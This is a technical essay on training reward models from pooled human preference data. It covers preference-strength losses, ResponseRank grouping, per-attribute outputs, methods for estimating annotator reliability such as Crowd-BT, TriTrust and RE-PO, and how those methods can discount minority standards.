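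Strength of preference closely tracked the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. Of the strongest preferences, 93.4% came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. But the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, so they had good reason to make them consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators, who gave ratings and preferences separately, were much less consistent with their own earlier answers.

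#### Leaving out disputed pairs

Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers kept the three preference labels closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three labels were more than two points apart. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

These rules can hide disagreement among annotators as well as remove it. Suppose five annotators give the labels −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The closest three are −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records the first response as "better", with no sign that two annotators preferred the other. If three annotators give −1, −1 and 1, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out of the dataset, although two of the three preferred the first response.

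Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878 after filtering. The researchers take this as a sign of good reliability, but selecting labels because they are similar raises kappa even if the annotators are careless.

Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree can exaggerate the preference a reward model learns. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, and the developer keeps a pair only if three randomly chosen annotators agree. All three choose A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027, so A wins 93% of the surviving pairs. The model learns a gap of 2.54 in log-odds instead of 0.85, exactly three times as large. If the dissenting 30% were making mistakes, the filter has removed noise and kept the right order, but the model is overconfident. If they hold different values, the filter has cut their share of the labels from 30% to 7%.

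Filtering improved scores on RewardBench. Restoring the 10% of pairs with widely spread labels lowered the best model's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every annotation instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3%. The researchers did not test restoring the 22%. RewardBench consists mainly of pairs with an intended right answer, so it is a poor test of how a reward model treats questions people disagree on.

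### Adding strength of preference to the loss

Let Δ be the preferred response's lead in score and m the stated strength, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

- Plain: −log σ(Δ)
- Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(Δ)

Meta introduced the margin loss in 2023 with its language model Llama 2. This loss favours a larger gap between two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for labels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If 90% of labels favour response A and all of them are marked "significantly better", the loss without a margin is lowest at a gap of 2.2, and the loss with a margin of 3 is lowest at 5.1.

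The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has its minimum at 2.2 in this example because it multiplies the labels on both sides by the same number. It makes strong preferences count more, as if the developer had copied a "much better" pair three times. The researchers argue that this suits human data because annotators make fewer mistakes about which response is better when the difference is large.

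Strength labels supply some of the information that plain comparisons lack. If half of a population gains 3 points from switching to response B and the other half loses 1, plain comparisons show only an even split. If the two halves label their preferences with strengths of 3 and 1, the scaled loss puts B ahead by log 3, or 1.1, and the margin loss puts it ahead by 1. Both results agree with average utility, provided everyone uses the strength labels in the same way.

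#### Training on ratings first

The researchers combined the formats by training a regression model to predict helpfulness ratings, then training it further on the comparisons. All their models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in 2024.

| Loss on comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
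| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, about the same as the best model trained only on comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between formats matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. They raised the combined model's score to 94.1% by moving its weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them. With that score, it ranked above more than 140 other reward models on RewardBench's public ranking on 1 October 2024.

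The order of training mattered, since a model trained on comparisons first and ratings second reached only 92.2%. The researchers suggest that its scores after the first stage were so far from the 0-to-4 range that regression began with very large errors.

Another model used pairs built from the HelpSteer2 ratings instead of direct comparisons in the second stage. It scored 92.9%, no better than regression alone. The converted pairs only repeat information already used in the regression stage, whereas direct comparisons distinguish between responses with equal ratings.

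These differences are small. With 2,985 test pairs, chance would typically shift a score near 93% by about half a point. The researchers also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which favours the method they tuned most. When they repeated the best two-stage run without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

The advantage of scaling over margins has not held up consistently. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller language models on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in seven of the twelve settings and lost in five. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, saying in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its benefit had diminished as the data grew. Meta still filtered pairs by stated strength of preference, training only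 on those where annotators had marked the preferred response as better or significantly better.

### "Much better" in two crowds

Giving "much better" a margin of 3 assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by the phrase. HelpSteer2 annotators are instructed to use it whenever one answer is correct and the other isn't. Annotators without that rule might call a small factual error a slight difference. MultiPref offers only "slight" and "clear" preferences, so a developer who merges it with HelpSteer2 has to decide whether "clear" should get a margin of 2 or 3.

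The multipliers are also arbitrary. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) follows an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, and uses 10, 3 or 1, so one "much better" judgment counts as much as ten slight preferences.

In a pooled dataset, a crowd that chooses stronger labels has more influence. Suppose one crowd marks 40% of its pairs "much better", 40% "better" and 20% "slightly better", while another marks 10%, 30% and 60%. With the scaled loss, the first crowd's pairs have an average weight of 2.2 and the second's have 1.5, even if both crowds see the same differences in quality. The margin loss requires a larger average score gap between the two responses for the first crowd's pairs.

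Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing the numbers by hand. Their reward model learns cut-off points on the scale of score gaps, and the probability of a label whose range runs from ζ₁ to ζ₂ is

σ(ζ₂ − Δ) − σ(ζ₁ − Δ).

For example, if "much better" starts at 1.5, an annotator comparing responses with a true gap of 2 chooses it 62% of the time, compared with 27% if it starts at 3. Fitting the cut-offs along with the scores estimates from the data where each label begins. The version that uses the same cut-offs in both directions had the highest average score in seven of the twelve settings, so it is a reasonable default but not clearly the best.

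A natural extension for pooled data would give each crowd its own cut-offs but share one set of scores, as the Rasch model gives annotators their own thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test this, because they trained on each dataset separately, but they did move between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels by one level. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Moderate differences in how people use strength words may therefore do little harm to the order of responses. The test does not show how these differences affect the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning also uses.

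On RewardBench pairs that the models got wrong, the average score gap was 3.8 with plain Bradley-Terry training and 0.5 with learned cut-offs. Afsharrad and colleagues read the smaller gap as less confidence in wrong answers, but their method penalises large cut-offs, which also shrinks the scores. A gap of 0.5 with learned cut-offs could therefore mean as much as a larger gap with plain training.

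### ResponseRank: comparing strength within groups

ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, ranks comparisons within a group by how strong the preference seems, and ignores the size of the strength signal. That signal can be a stated strength, response time, or agreement among several annotators. If annotators use strength words differently, each annotator's comparisons form a separate group. An annotator's "clear" preference then ranks above their own "slight" preferences, but the method does not compare it with another annotator's.

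Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest. Let s₁, …, s_k be the reward model's score gaps for them, each measured as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. An artificial last item with a gap of zero goes at the end. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, gives the probability of this order by picking the items one at a time:

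loss = − sum over j of log [ e^(s_j) / (e^(s_j) + … + e^(s_k) + 1) ].

The 1 in the denominator comes from the artificial item, since e⁰ = 1. Every comparison has to rank above that item, which pushes the comparison's gap above zero, so the model learns the direction of the preference. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to −log σ(s₁), the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Pairs without a strength signal can therefore go into the same training run, each as a group of one.

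For example, suppose an annotator has one clear preference and one slight one. If the model assigns a gap of 2 to the clear preference and 0.5 to the slight one, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the gaps raises the loss to 1.93. Bradley-Terry training does not distinguish these cases, because its total loss is 0.60 in both.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the grouping on artificial data. They simulated people who chose faster when their preference was stronger, and split the comparisons into five groups with different overall speeds. With 50 training comparisons and noisy choices, Bradley-Terry, which ignores response times, reached 76.9% accuracy, and ResponseRank reached 80.8%. When the researchers put all the comparisons into one group, ResponseRank's accuracy fell to 71.0%, below Bradley-Terry's. Grouping made almost no difference when all the groups had the same speed, with the grouped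 and ungrouped versions both reaching about 81%.

The test on MultiPref was closer to real reward modelling. For each pair, the researchers drew one of the four annotations at random as the training label. They left out ties, which made up 26% of annotations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30 random splits. The table gives average scores on RewardBench and on the harder RewardBench 2.

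| Strength signal | Groups | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | – | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | Random pairs | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | Same annotator, similar text length | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | Same annotator | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | Not separated by annotator | 80.0 | 55.6 |

The largest gain, 3 points on RewardBench 2, came from using agreement among annotators as the signal. This result doesn't show whether separating annotators helps, because all four annotators contribute to the signal and Kaufmann and colleagues compared it across the whole dataset. This version was also trained on information from all four labels, whereas the Bradley-Terry model was trained on only one. When the researchers gave the Bradley-Terry model the same agreement scores as target probabilities, it improved by only 0.5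 points, which was not statistically significant. The ranking loss therefore seems to make better use of the extra labels.

The result for stated strength, grouped by annotator, is more relevant to a developer merging data from several crowds. Its gain of 0.6 points was not statistically significant either. Because there were only two strength labels, a group could usually hold just one clear and one slight preference, and a third of the comparisons had no partner. Datasets with finer strength scales might benefit more. Response time failed because it hardly reflected strength in MultiPref. Its median rank correlation with agreement within annotators was −0.08, and the recorded times also included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions.

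ResponseRank requires a record of which annotator or crowd produced each label, which many released datasets lack. It also does not resolve conflicts between standards. If one crowd clearly prefers full answers and another clearly prefers refusals, grouping keeps their strength scales separate, but the model still fits both preferences with one score.

### One output for each attribute

Rating datasets often cover different attributes. HelpSteer2 has ratings for verbosity but not for honesty, while UltraFeedback covers honesty but not verbosity. A developer can train a reward model with one output per attribute instead of converting all the data to pairs or averaging the attributes. Haoxiang Wang, Wei Xiong and colleagues built an early example in 2024, ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs trained on ratings from several datasets.

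Each response in such a mixture has ratings for only some attributes. The usual remedy is to mask the missing ones, meaning that they contribute nothing to the loss:

loss = sum over k of a_k × (r_k(x, y) − g_k)²,

where r_k is the model's score for attribute k, g_k is the annotator's rating, and a_k is 1 if the source rated that attribute and 0 if it did not. A HelpSteer2 response then trains the five HelpSteer2 outputs and the network layers that all outputs share. Filling the gaps with zeros instead would teach the model that every HelpSteer2 response is completely dishonest.

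Attributes with the same name need not belong together. The original HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both rate helpfulness, but the first used people and a five-point scale, while the second used GPT-4 and a ten-point scale. ArmoRM's developers rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 but kept separate outputs for similar attributes, because the judges and rubrics differed. Separate outputs prevent a lenient source from raising another source's scores. (A related design has one output for each labelling objective.)

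Masking does not supply the missing information. If only a dataset of risky requests has safety ratings, the safety output has to extrapolate when it scores a recipe. Without anchor items, we cannot tell from the data how a 0.8 on one source's helpfulness output compares with a 0.8 on another's.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so someone has to choose weights to combine a model's outputs. For their five-output model, Wang and colleagues tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, some four million in all, and kept the one that scored highest on RewardBench. Even though they chose the weights using RewardBench itself, the model scored 92.4% on it, slightly below the 93.0% of the model trained on helpfulness alone.

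ArmoRM uses a small additional network to choose the attribute weights for each prompt. This network learns from preference pairs while the attribute outputs stay fixed. The ratings therefore determine what each attribute means, and the pairs determine how much it counts, so it is especially important that the pairs come from the target population and follow the target standard.

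## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Standard Bradley-Terry training counts every label equally, whether it comes from an annotator who picks the better response 95% of the time or one who picks it 60% of the time. A preference dataset usually contains only the annotators' opinions, with no correct answers to check them against, so the developer has to estimate each annotator's reliability and the quality of the responses together.

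### Two models of an unreliable annotator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer. According to the documentation for the statistical software Stan, the model has a true category for each item, a frequency for each category, and each observer's probability of giving each answer when a particular category is true.

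The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm estimates all of these by alternating between two steps. It uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be the true one, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates. Suppose the current estimates are that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers response A, the others prefer B, and nothing else favours either. The probability that A is better is

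(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8,

so the careful annotator outvotes the other two. The next step credits the first annotator with 0.8 of a correct answer on this pair and each of the others with 0.2.

This method needs several labels per item, and most preference pairs have only one. In Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, the solution is to give every item a score, as Bradley-Terry does. Other people's comparisons of A with C and of C with B then provide evidence about an annotator who compared A with B. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a chance η of reporting the label that the Bradley-Terry model produces, and a chance 1 − η of reporting the opposite. If A leads B by Δ,

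P(annotator prefers A) = η σ(Δ) + (1 − η) σ(−Δ).

When η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When η = 0.5, the annotator chooses at random, and the labels have no effect on the scores. When η = 0, the annotator always reports the opposite preference, and the model corrects for this by reversing the labels.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, started from Louis Thurstone's 1927 account of comparison, in which a person perceives each item's score with some random noise and picks whichever seems higher. They let the amount of noise differ between annotators. For the type of noise that leads to Bradley-Terry, the result is the reliability formula that Sun and colleagues also use:

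P(annotator prefers A) = σ(β × Δ).

Jin and colleagues also let the coefficient β be negative, for annotators who tend to choose the worse item.

These models make different predictions for easy pairs. Suppose an annotator picks the better response 55% of the time when the gap is 1, which corresponds to β = 0.2 in the coefficient model and η = 0.61 in Crowd-BT. When the gap is 10, the coefficient model predicts 88% accuracy, while Crowd-BT predicts only 61%. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the answer is, and the coefficient model suits those who miss small differences but notice large ones.

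### What equal pooling does to the gaps between scores

Suppose a careful annotator with β = 2 and a hurried one with β = 0.2 each supply half the labels, and a developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the pooled labels.

| True gap | Careful annotator prefers A | Hurried annotator prefers A | Pooled rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 55% | 72% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 60% | 79% | 1.33 |
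| 4 | almost 100% | 69% | 84% | 1.69 |

Doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 raises the fitted gap by less than half. The careful annotator is right nearly every time when the gap is 1, so any further increase in the fitted gap must come mostly from the hurried annotator, whose choices barely respond to the true gap. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would give the same fitted gap with more precision.

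If both annotators label a random share of every kind of prompt, the distortion is the same everywhere, and a larger true gap still gets a larger fitted gap. The distortion is much more harmful when they label different kinds of prompts. If the careful annotator labels only medical questions and the hurried one labels only requests for recipes, a true gap of 1 is fitted as 2 on the medical questions and 0.2 on the recipes. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model strongly towards better medical answers and very little towards better recipes.

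It can even reverse the order of responses to a new prompt. Suppose the network learns how much weight to give accuracy mostly from the medical labels, and how much to give clarity mostly from the recipe labels. One answer to a new question is 1 point better than another on accuracy and 3 points worse on clarity, so it should lose by 2. But the network has learned to multiply accuracy differences by 2 and clarity differences by 0.2, so the answer wins by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

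Estimating the coefficients removes this distortion, since σ(2 × 1) and σ(0.2 × 1) both correspond to a true gap of 1. But the labels determine only the product of coefficient and gap. Doubling all scores and halving all coefficients changes no prediction, so a coefficient measures how reliable an annotator is relative to the others. A developer who wants to predict how often the target population will prefer A therefore has to multiply the score gap by that population's own coefficient.

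### How much the correction helps with real crowds

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the coefficient model with a version of the EM algorithm called BoRaEM. While the scores are held fixed, it updates an annotator's coefficient to

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²),

where d is the chosen item's lead in score and κ is a positive number that the algorithm recalculates in each round. Choosing a lower-scored item makes d negative. The coefficient is therefore positive if the annotator's choices mostly follow the scores, near zero if they don't depend on them, and negative if they mostly go the other way. An annotator who picks the higher-scored item in seven of ten pairs, all with a gap of 1, ends up with a coefficient of 0.85.

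Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real crowds. In the larger dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. Bradley-Terry scores ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and BoRaEM ordered 79.21% correctly. BoRaEM probably had little left to correct, because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps. The smaller dataset has 11,763 judgements of which reading passage is harder. Accuracy there rose from 68.0% to 69.6% with BoRaEM and to 70.0% with Crowd-BT. When the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all workers, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking got much worse, while the methods that estimate reliability worsened less.

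Jin and colleagues showed workers pairs of countries from a set of 15 and asked which had more people. There were 199 workers. The rank correlations they report imply that, of the 105 possible pairs, Bradley-Terry put 92 in the right order, Crowd-BT 93 and the coefficient model 94.

A shortage of labels per person may also explain the small gains. Workers averaged 61 comparisons each in the face data and 19 in the reading data. With 20 labels on pairs with a gap of 1, the estimate for an annotator whose true coefficient is 1 has a standard error of 0.5, which is too large to tell a careful annotator from a hurried one. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 500 labels. In one of Jin and colleagues' simulations with sparse data and equally accurate annotators, estimating the coefficients made the ranking slightly worse than assuming they were equal.

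In all these tasks, somebody can look up the right answer. The results support estimating reliability when annotators are trying to report the same fact. It is much safer to assume they are doing so when they estimate ages and populations than when they choose the best reply to a worried student.

### Learning trust and reward together

The methods so far give scores to a fixed list of items, but a reward model has to score new responses. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, therefore put a neural network in place of the list. Their method, TriTrust, learns a reward R and a trust value αₖ for each annotator k at the same time. The model for a label is again the coefficient model:

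P(annotator k prefers i to j) = σ(αₖ × ΔR), where ΔR = R(i) − R(j).

The gradient of the loss with respect to an annotator's trust is

sum over the annotator's pairs of [σ(αₖ × ΔR) − y] × ΔR,

where y is 1 if the annotator preferred i and 0 otherwise. Training moves trust in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose an annotator's trust is 1 and the reward puts i ahead by 2, so the predicted chance of choosing i is 0.88. If the annotator chooses i, the term is −0.12 × 2 = −0.24, and trust rises a little. If the annotator chooses j, the term is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and trust falls a lot. The two effects balance for someone who chooses i 88% of the time. For someone who chooses at random, the average term is 0.76, which pushes trust down towards zero. Someone who usually chooses j pushes it below zero, and training then counts that person's choices as votes for the other option.

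#### Which way is up?

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the trust values almost completely, provided that comparisons connect all the items and shared pairs connect all the annotators. However, a reward R with trusts αₖ fits exactly as well as aR + b with trusts αₖ/a, for any constant b and any nonzero a. TriTrust divides every trust by the largest absolute value among them, so a can only be 1 or −1.

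The constant b is harmless, as in any Bradley-Terry model, but the sign matters because a policy trained on a reward that ranks everything backwards would learn the worst behaviour available. Such a reward fits the labels as well as the true one if every good annotator is modelled as an adversary.

The fit can't determine the sign, so the sign depends on where training starts. TriTrust starts with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every annotator, so its first step is ordinary Bradley-Terry training with every label counted equally. If reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition, that step moves the reward in the right direction, and later steps raise trust in the annotators who agree with it. They tested this by running each mixture of simulated annotators 200 times, and the table shows how often training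 found the right sign.

| Simulated annotators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

In tests with ten annotators, covering every possible mixture of reliable and adversarial ones, the method found the right sign in about 99% of runs where reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It failed when adversarial annotators were the majority. When the initial rewards are random and large, the result depends mainly on which annotators happen to agree with them.

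#### Policy tests in simulated control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards, but only in simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or a robot arm open a door. The tests involved no language models, and programs rather than people supplied the preference labels. In a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, one of the four simulated annotators always favoured the worse behaviour. TriTrust's policy succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. The best rival method succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust, and a standard method that weights all annotators equally had a success rate near zero.

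An adversary, who always picks the wrong answer, can be more useful than an annotator who guesses. Once the method has identified the adversary, it can reverse their labels to get the right answers. In the walking task, with 500 comparisons from two reliable annotators and three who guessed, the policy earned an average return of 263. Replacing one of the guessers with an adversary raised the average return to 533.

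The researchers also trained the same reward network with Crowd-BT's formula, and it reached a return of about 850 in the walking task, compared with 950 for TriTrust. Both formulas can represent these simulated annotators exactly, so the difference comes from how well training worked and isn't evidence about which formula describes people better.

The proof does not cover these policy tests, because each annotator labelled separate pairs. Only the shared network connected the annotators, and the strength of that connection depends on how much the network generalises from one annotator's items to another's. Annotators in pooled preference datasets usually label separate pairs too, so the same limits apply.

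### Annotator reliability in language-model training

The method in *RE-PO* uses Crowd-BT's formula to train language models. It works with algorithms such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjust a language model directly on preference pairs and treat its own probabilities as an implicit reward. For each label, the method calculates the probability that it is correct:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)],

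where p is the probability that the current model gives to the annotator's choice and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. Training pulls the model towards the annotator's choice with weight w and towards the other response with weight 1 − w. The new estimate of η is the average w over the annotator's labels.

For an annotator with η = 0.9, w is 0.9 if the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If the model gives the annotator's choice a 10% chance, w is 0.5, and the label counts equally as a vote for each response. At 2%, w falls to 0.16, and the label counts mainly as a vote for the response the annotator rejected.

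*RE-PO* reports one experiment with real, identified annotators, the 227 people in MultiPref. Estimating their reliability raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, where a language model judges the answers, from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from knowing who gave each label. The other main experiments used data without annotator identities, so the researchers treated all the labels as if one person had given them. The gains with DPO were similar, at 3.3 points for the Llama model and 7.0 for the Mistral model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting individual labels to which the language model assigns low probability. Training on MultiPref with one reliability estimate shared by all annotators would show how much the identities add.

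The only direct check of the reliability estimates used simulated annotators. The researchers copied a dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and found that the estimates closely followed the true error rate. This is good evidence that the method can detect random mistakes, but it doesn't show that the people in MultiPref with low estimates were making them.

Hosseini and colleagues mention two related language-model methods. RGPO (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and their underlying consensus from inconsistent human feedback, and scales the training updates to match. RAPL (2025) estimates the reliability of each judgement instead of each person.

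### When another standard looks like error

All these methods assume that an annotator who disagrees with the shared score is making a mistake. Chen and colleagues make this explicit by grouping people who "misunderstand the labeling criteria" with malicious annotators. But in a pooled dataset, an annotator may disagree with the shared score because they correctly followed different criteria.

Suppose 70% of annotators want full answers to risky questions and 30% want cautious ones. They agree about everything else and are equally careful, each with a coefficient of 1. The two responses in each pair differ in score by 2, and 40% of the prompts are risky. A member of the minority agrees with the majority's scores on 88% of ordinary pairs and 12% of risky ones, or 58% overall. If the scores follow the majority, this person's best-fitting coefficient is about 0.15.

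The estimate gives a careful annotator a coefficient close to that of someone who is guessing. A label's influence on the reward is roughly proportional to this coefficient, so the minority's share of the influence falls from 30% to about 6%. TriTrust adds a weight that suppresses annotators with low trust more strongly, which would lower the share to about 1%. The minority also loses influence on ordinary questions, where its labels are as good as anyone's.

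If risky prompts made up 60% of the data, the coefficient would be −0.15, and training would start to reverse the minority's labels. If a source contained only risky prompts, the coefficient would be −1, and the reward model would treat every vote for caution as a full vote against caution. HH-RLHF is close to this case. Accuracy between its two halves is below chance, so the harmlessness workers would probably get a negative coefficient if the scores came from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Training on both halves together might avoid this if the network can infer the objective from the prompt.

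Reversing an annotator's labels is useful only if their standard is the exact opposite of the target standard. For example, an annotator whose rubric favours short answers might disagree with the target labels on most pairs, but reversing those labels would train the reward model to always prefer longer answers, even though the target standard doesn't.

Discounting a minority is right if its members followed an outdated rubric, but the algorithm favours the larger group regardless of which group the designers agree with. If 200 crowd workers follow an old rubric and 20 specialists follow the target standard, the algorithm rates the specialists as unreliable and gives their labels less weight than plain pooling would.

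In language-model training, the starting model also affects which annotators look reliable. *RE-PO* starts from models that already have preferences, and warns that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. Jha found that three language models agreed with MultiPref's crowd workers more often than with its experts. A method that judges annotators partly by a language model's opinions could therefore rate the experts as less reliable than the crowd workers, even if its designers trust the experts more. *RE-PO*'s histograms of reliability don't separate the two groups, so they don't show whether this happened.

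A single reliability score per annotator cannot represent someone who is reliable on one kind of question but follows a different standard on another. Keeping a separate reward for each group can represent such an annotator, but the developer first needs to know whether a low score reflects carelessness or disagreement.

### Gold questions, repeated labels and trusted pairs

Gold questions are test items whose answers the developer already knows. Shejole and colleagues describe them as the default way for crowdsourcing platforms to measure annotators' competence. They are most useful here when the answer is the same under every reasonable standard, for example when one response is in the wrong language. Annotators who fail such questions are careless or confused, while those who pass them but differ from the shared score on other items probably hold a different view.

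Obvious questions don't show how well someone judges close pairs, though, and the answers to harder ones tend to depend on the standard used. If the developer sets the answers with its rubric, the test measures agreement with that rubric. This helps to find labels close to the target preferences, but it doesn't measure care. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without expert answers could use pairs that more than ten people have labelled with at least 90% agreement. Such pairs can detect carelessness, but if the annotators with a different standard are a small enough minority, the answers will reflect the majority's standard. The tests are also imprecise. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time, the score on 20 gold questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

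Having annotators judge the same pair twice measures their consistency without requiring right answers. In the example above, the minority member and an unreliable annotator with a coefficient of 0.15 both agree with the majority's scores 58% of the time. But the minority member gives the same answer twice on 79% of pairs, compared with 51% for the unreliable annotator.

When annotators label the same pair twice, remembering their first answer can make them look more consistent than they are. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the two responses the second time. Consistency also shows only that an annotator has a stable standard, which might still be the wrong one for the reward model. Having different people label the same pairs can reveal a minority whose members agree with one another on the pairs where they oppose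 the majority.

A trusted validation set, labelled by the target population under the target standard, addresses whose standard the reward should follow, which the other two methods leave open. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a 2025 method by Pavel Czempin and others estimates annotators' expertise along with the reward and uses a trusted subset to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

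Even a tiny set of trusted labels can show whether the learned reward is reversed. If the right reward agrees with 70% of trusted labels and its reverse with 30%, a majority of 25 pairs will identify the right one about 98% of the time. Comparing two ways of estimating reliability is much harder, because their accuracies may differ by only a point or two, which is less than the margin of error even with 400 pairs. The set also has to include the kinds of prompts on which annotators' standards conflict. If it contains no risky questions, a model that has reversed every vote for caution can still get a perfect score.

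## Telling the reward model which standard a label follows

A developer who knows which rubric or crowd produced each label can give the reward model that information along with the text. With source conditioning, as this is called, the score becomes r(x, y, c), where c is the context behind the label, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B under c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c)).

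The model can rank introducing the dog and the cat slowly above feeding them side by side when c is a rubric that puts accuracy first, and reverse that ranking when c is a rubric that favours easy advice. Neither source has to outvote the other, whereas under the Borda count one of them would.

The context c helps only if it changes how the model compares two responses. If the network can only add a fixed amount for each source, so that r(x, y, c) = r(x, y) + h(c), then h(c) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, and every prediction stays the same. The network has to combine c with features of the response, for example by giving caution more weight under one rubric than under another.

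There are several ways to supply the context. (Latent groups are groups that training infers from patterns in the labels.)

| Form of context | What training needs | What the developer supplies at use |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric as text | The rubric behind each label, and many different rubrics | Any rubric, including a new one |
| Dataset or objective label | A label on every pair | One of the labels from training |
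| Separate outputs on a shared network | A label on every pair | A choice of output, or weights for combining outputs |
| Learned annotator vector | An annotator ID on every pair, and several pairs per annotator | A known annotator's vector, or a few labels from a new person |
| Latent groups | No IDs, but often several labels per pair | A choice of group, or a rule for combining groups |

### When each objective has its own prompts

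Telling the reward model which objective each label follows may not be enough if each objective comes with its own kind of prompt, as in HH-RLHF. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested this on the version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added counterfactual labels (labels under the opposite objective).

The researchers built six training sets, each with 30,000 pairs split equally between the two objectives. The sets differed in ρ, the share of pairs whose objective matched the prompt type, meaning the half of the dataset the prompt came from. At ρ = 1, the objective always matched the prompt type, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, the prompt type gave no information about the objective. The reward models received the objective but not the prompt type.

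All three architectures started from fixed numerical representations of the text, produced by the language model Llama-3-8B:

- The base model passes the text representation and the objective label through one small network.
- The multihead model turns the text into a shared representation and then has a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training changes the representation so that the guesses fail, while the two outputs still have to fit the preference labels. The aim is to remove information about the prompt type and keep whatever affects preferences.

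The table shows accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five runs. In mismatched pairs, the prompt comes from one half of the dataset and the label follows the other half's objective.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
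| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When objective and prompt type coincide fully in the data, all three models stay below 55% on mismatched pairs. An ordinary held-out test would miss this failure because a random sample of that data contains only matched pairs, on which the adversarial model performs at its best. But a developer who wants to score every response for both helpfulness and harmlessness has to use each objective's output on the other objective's prompts.

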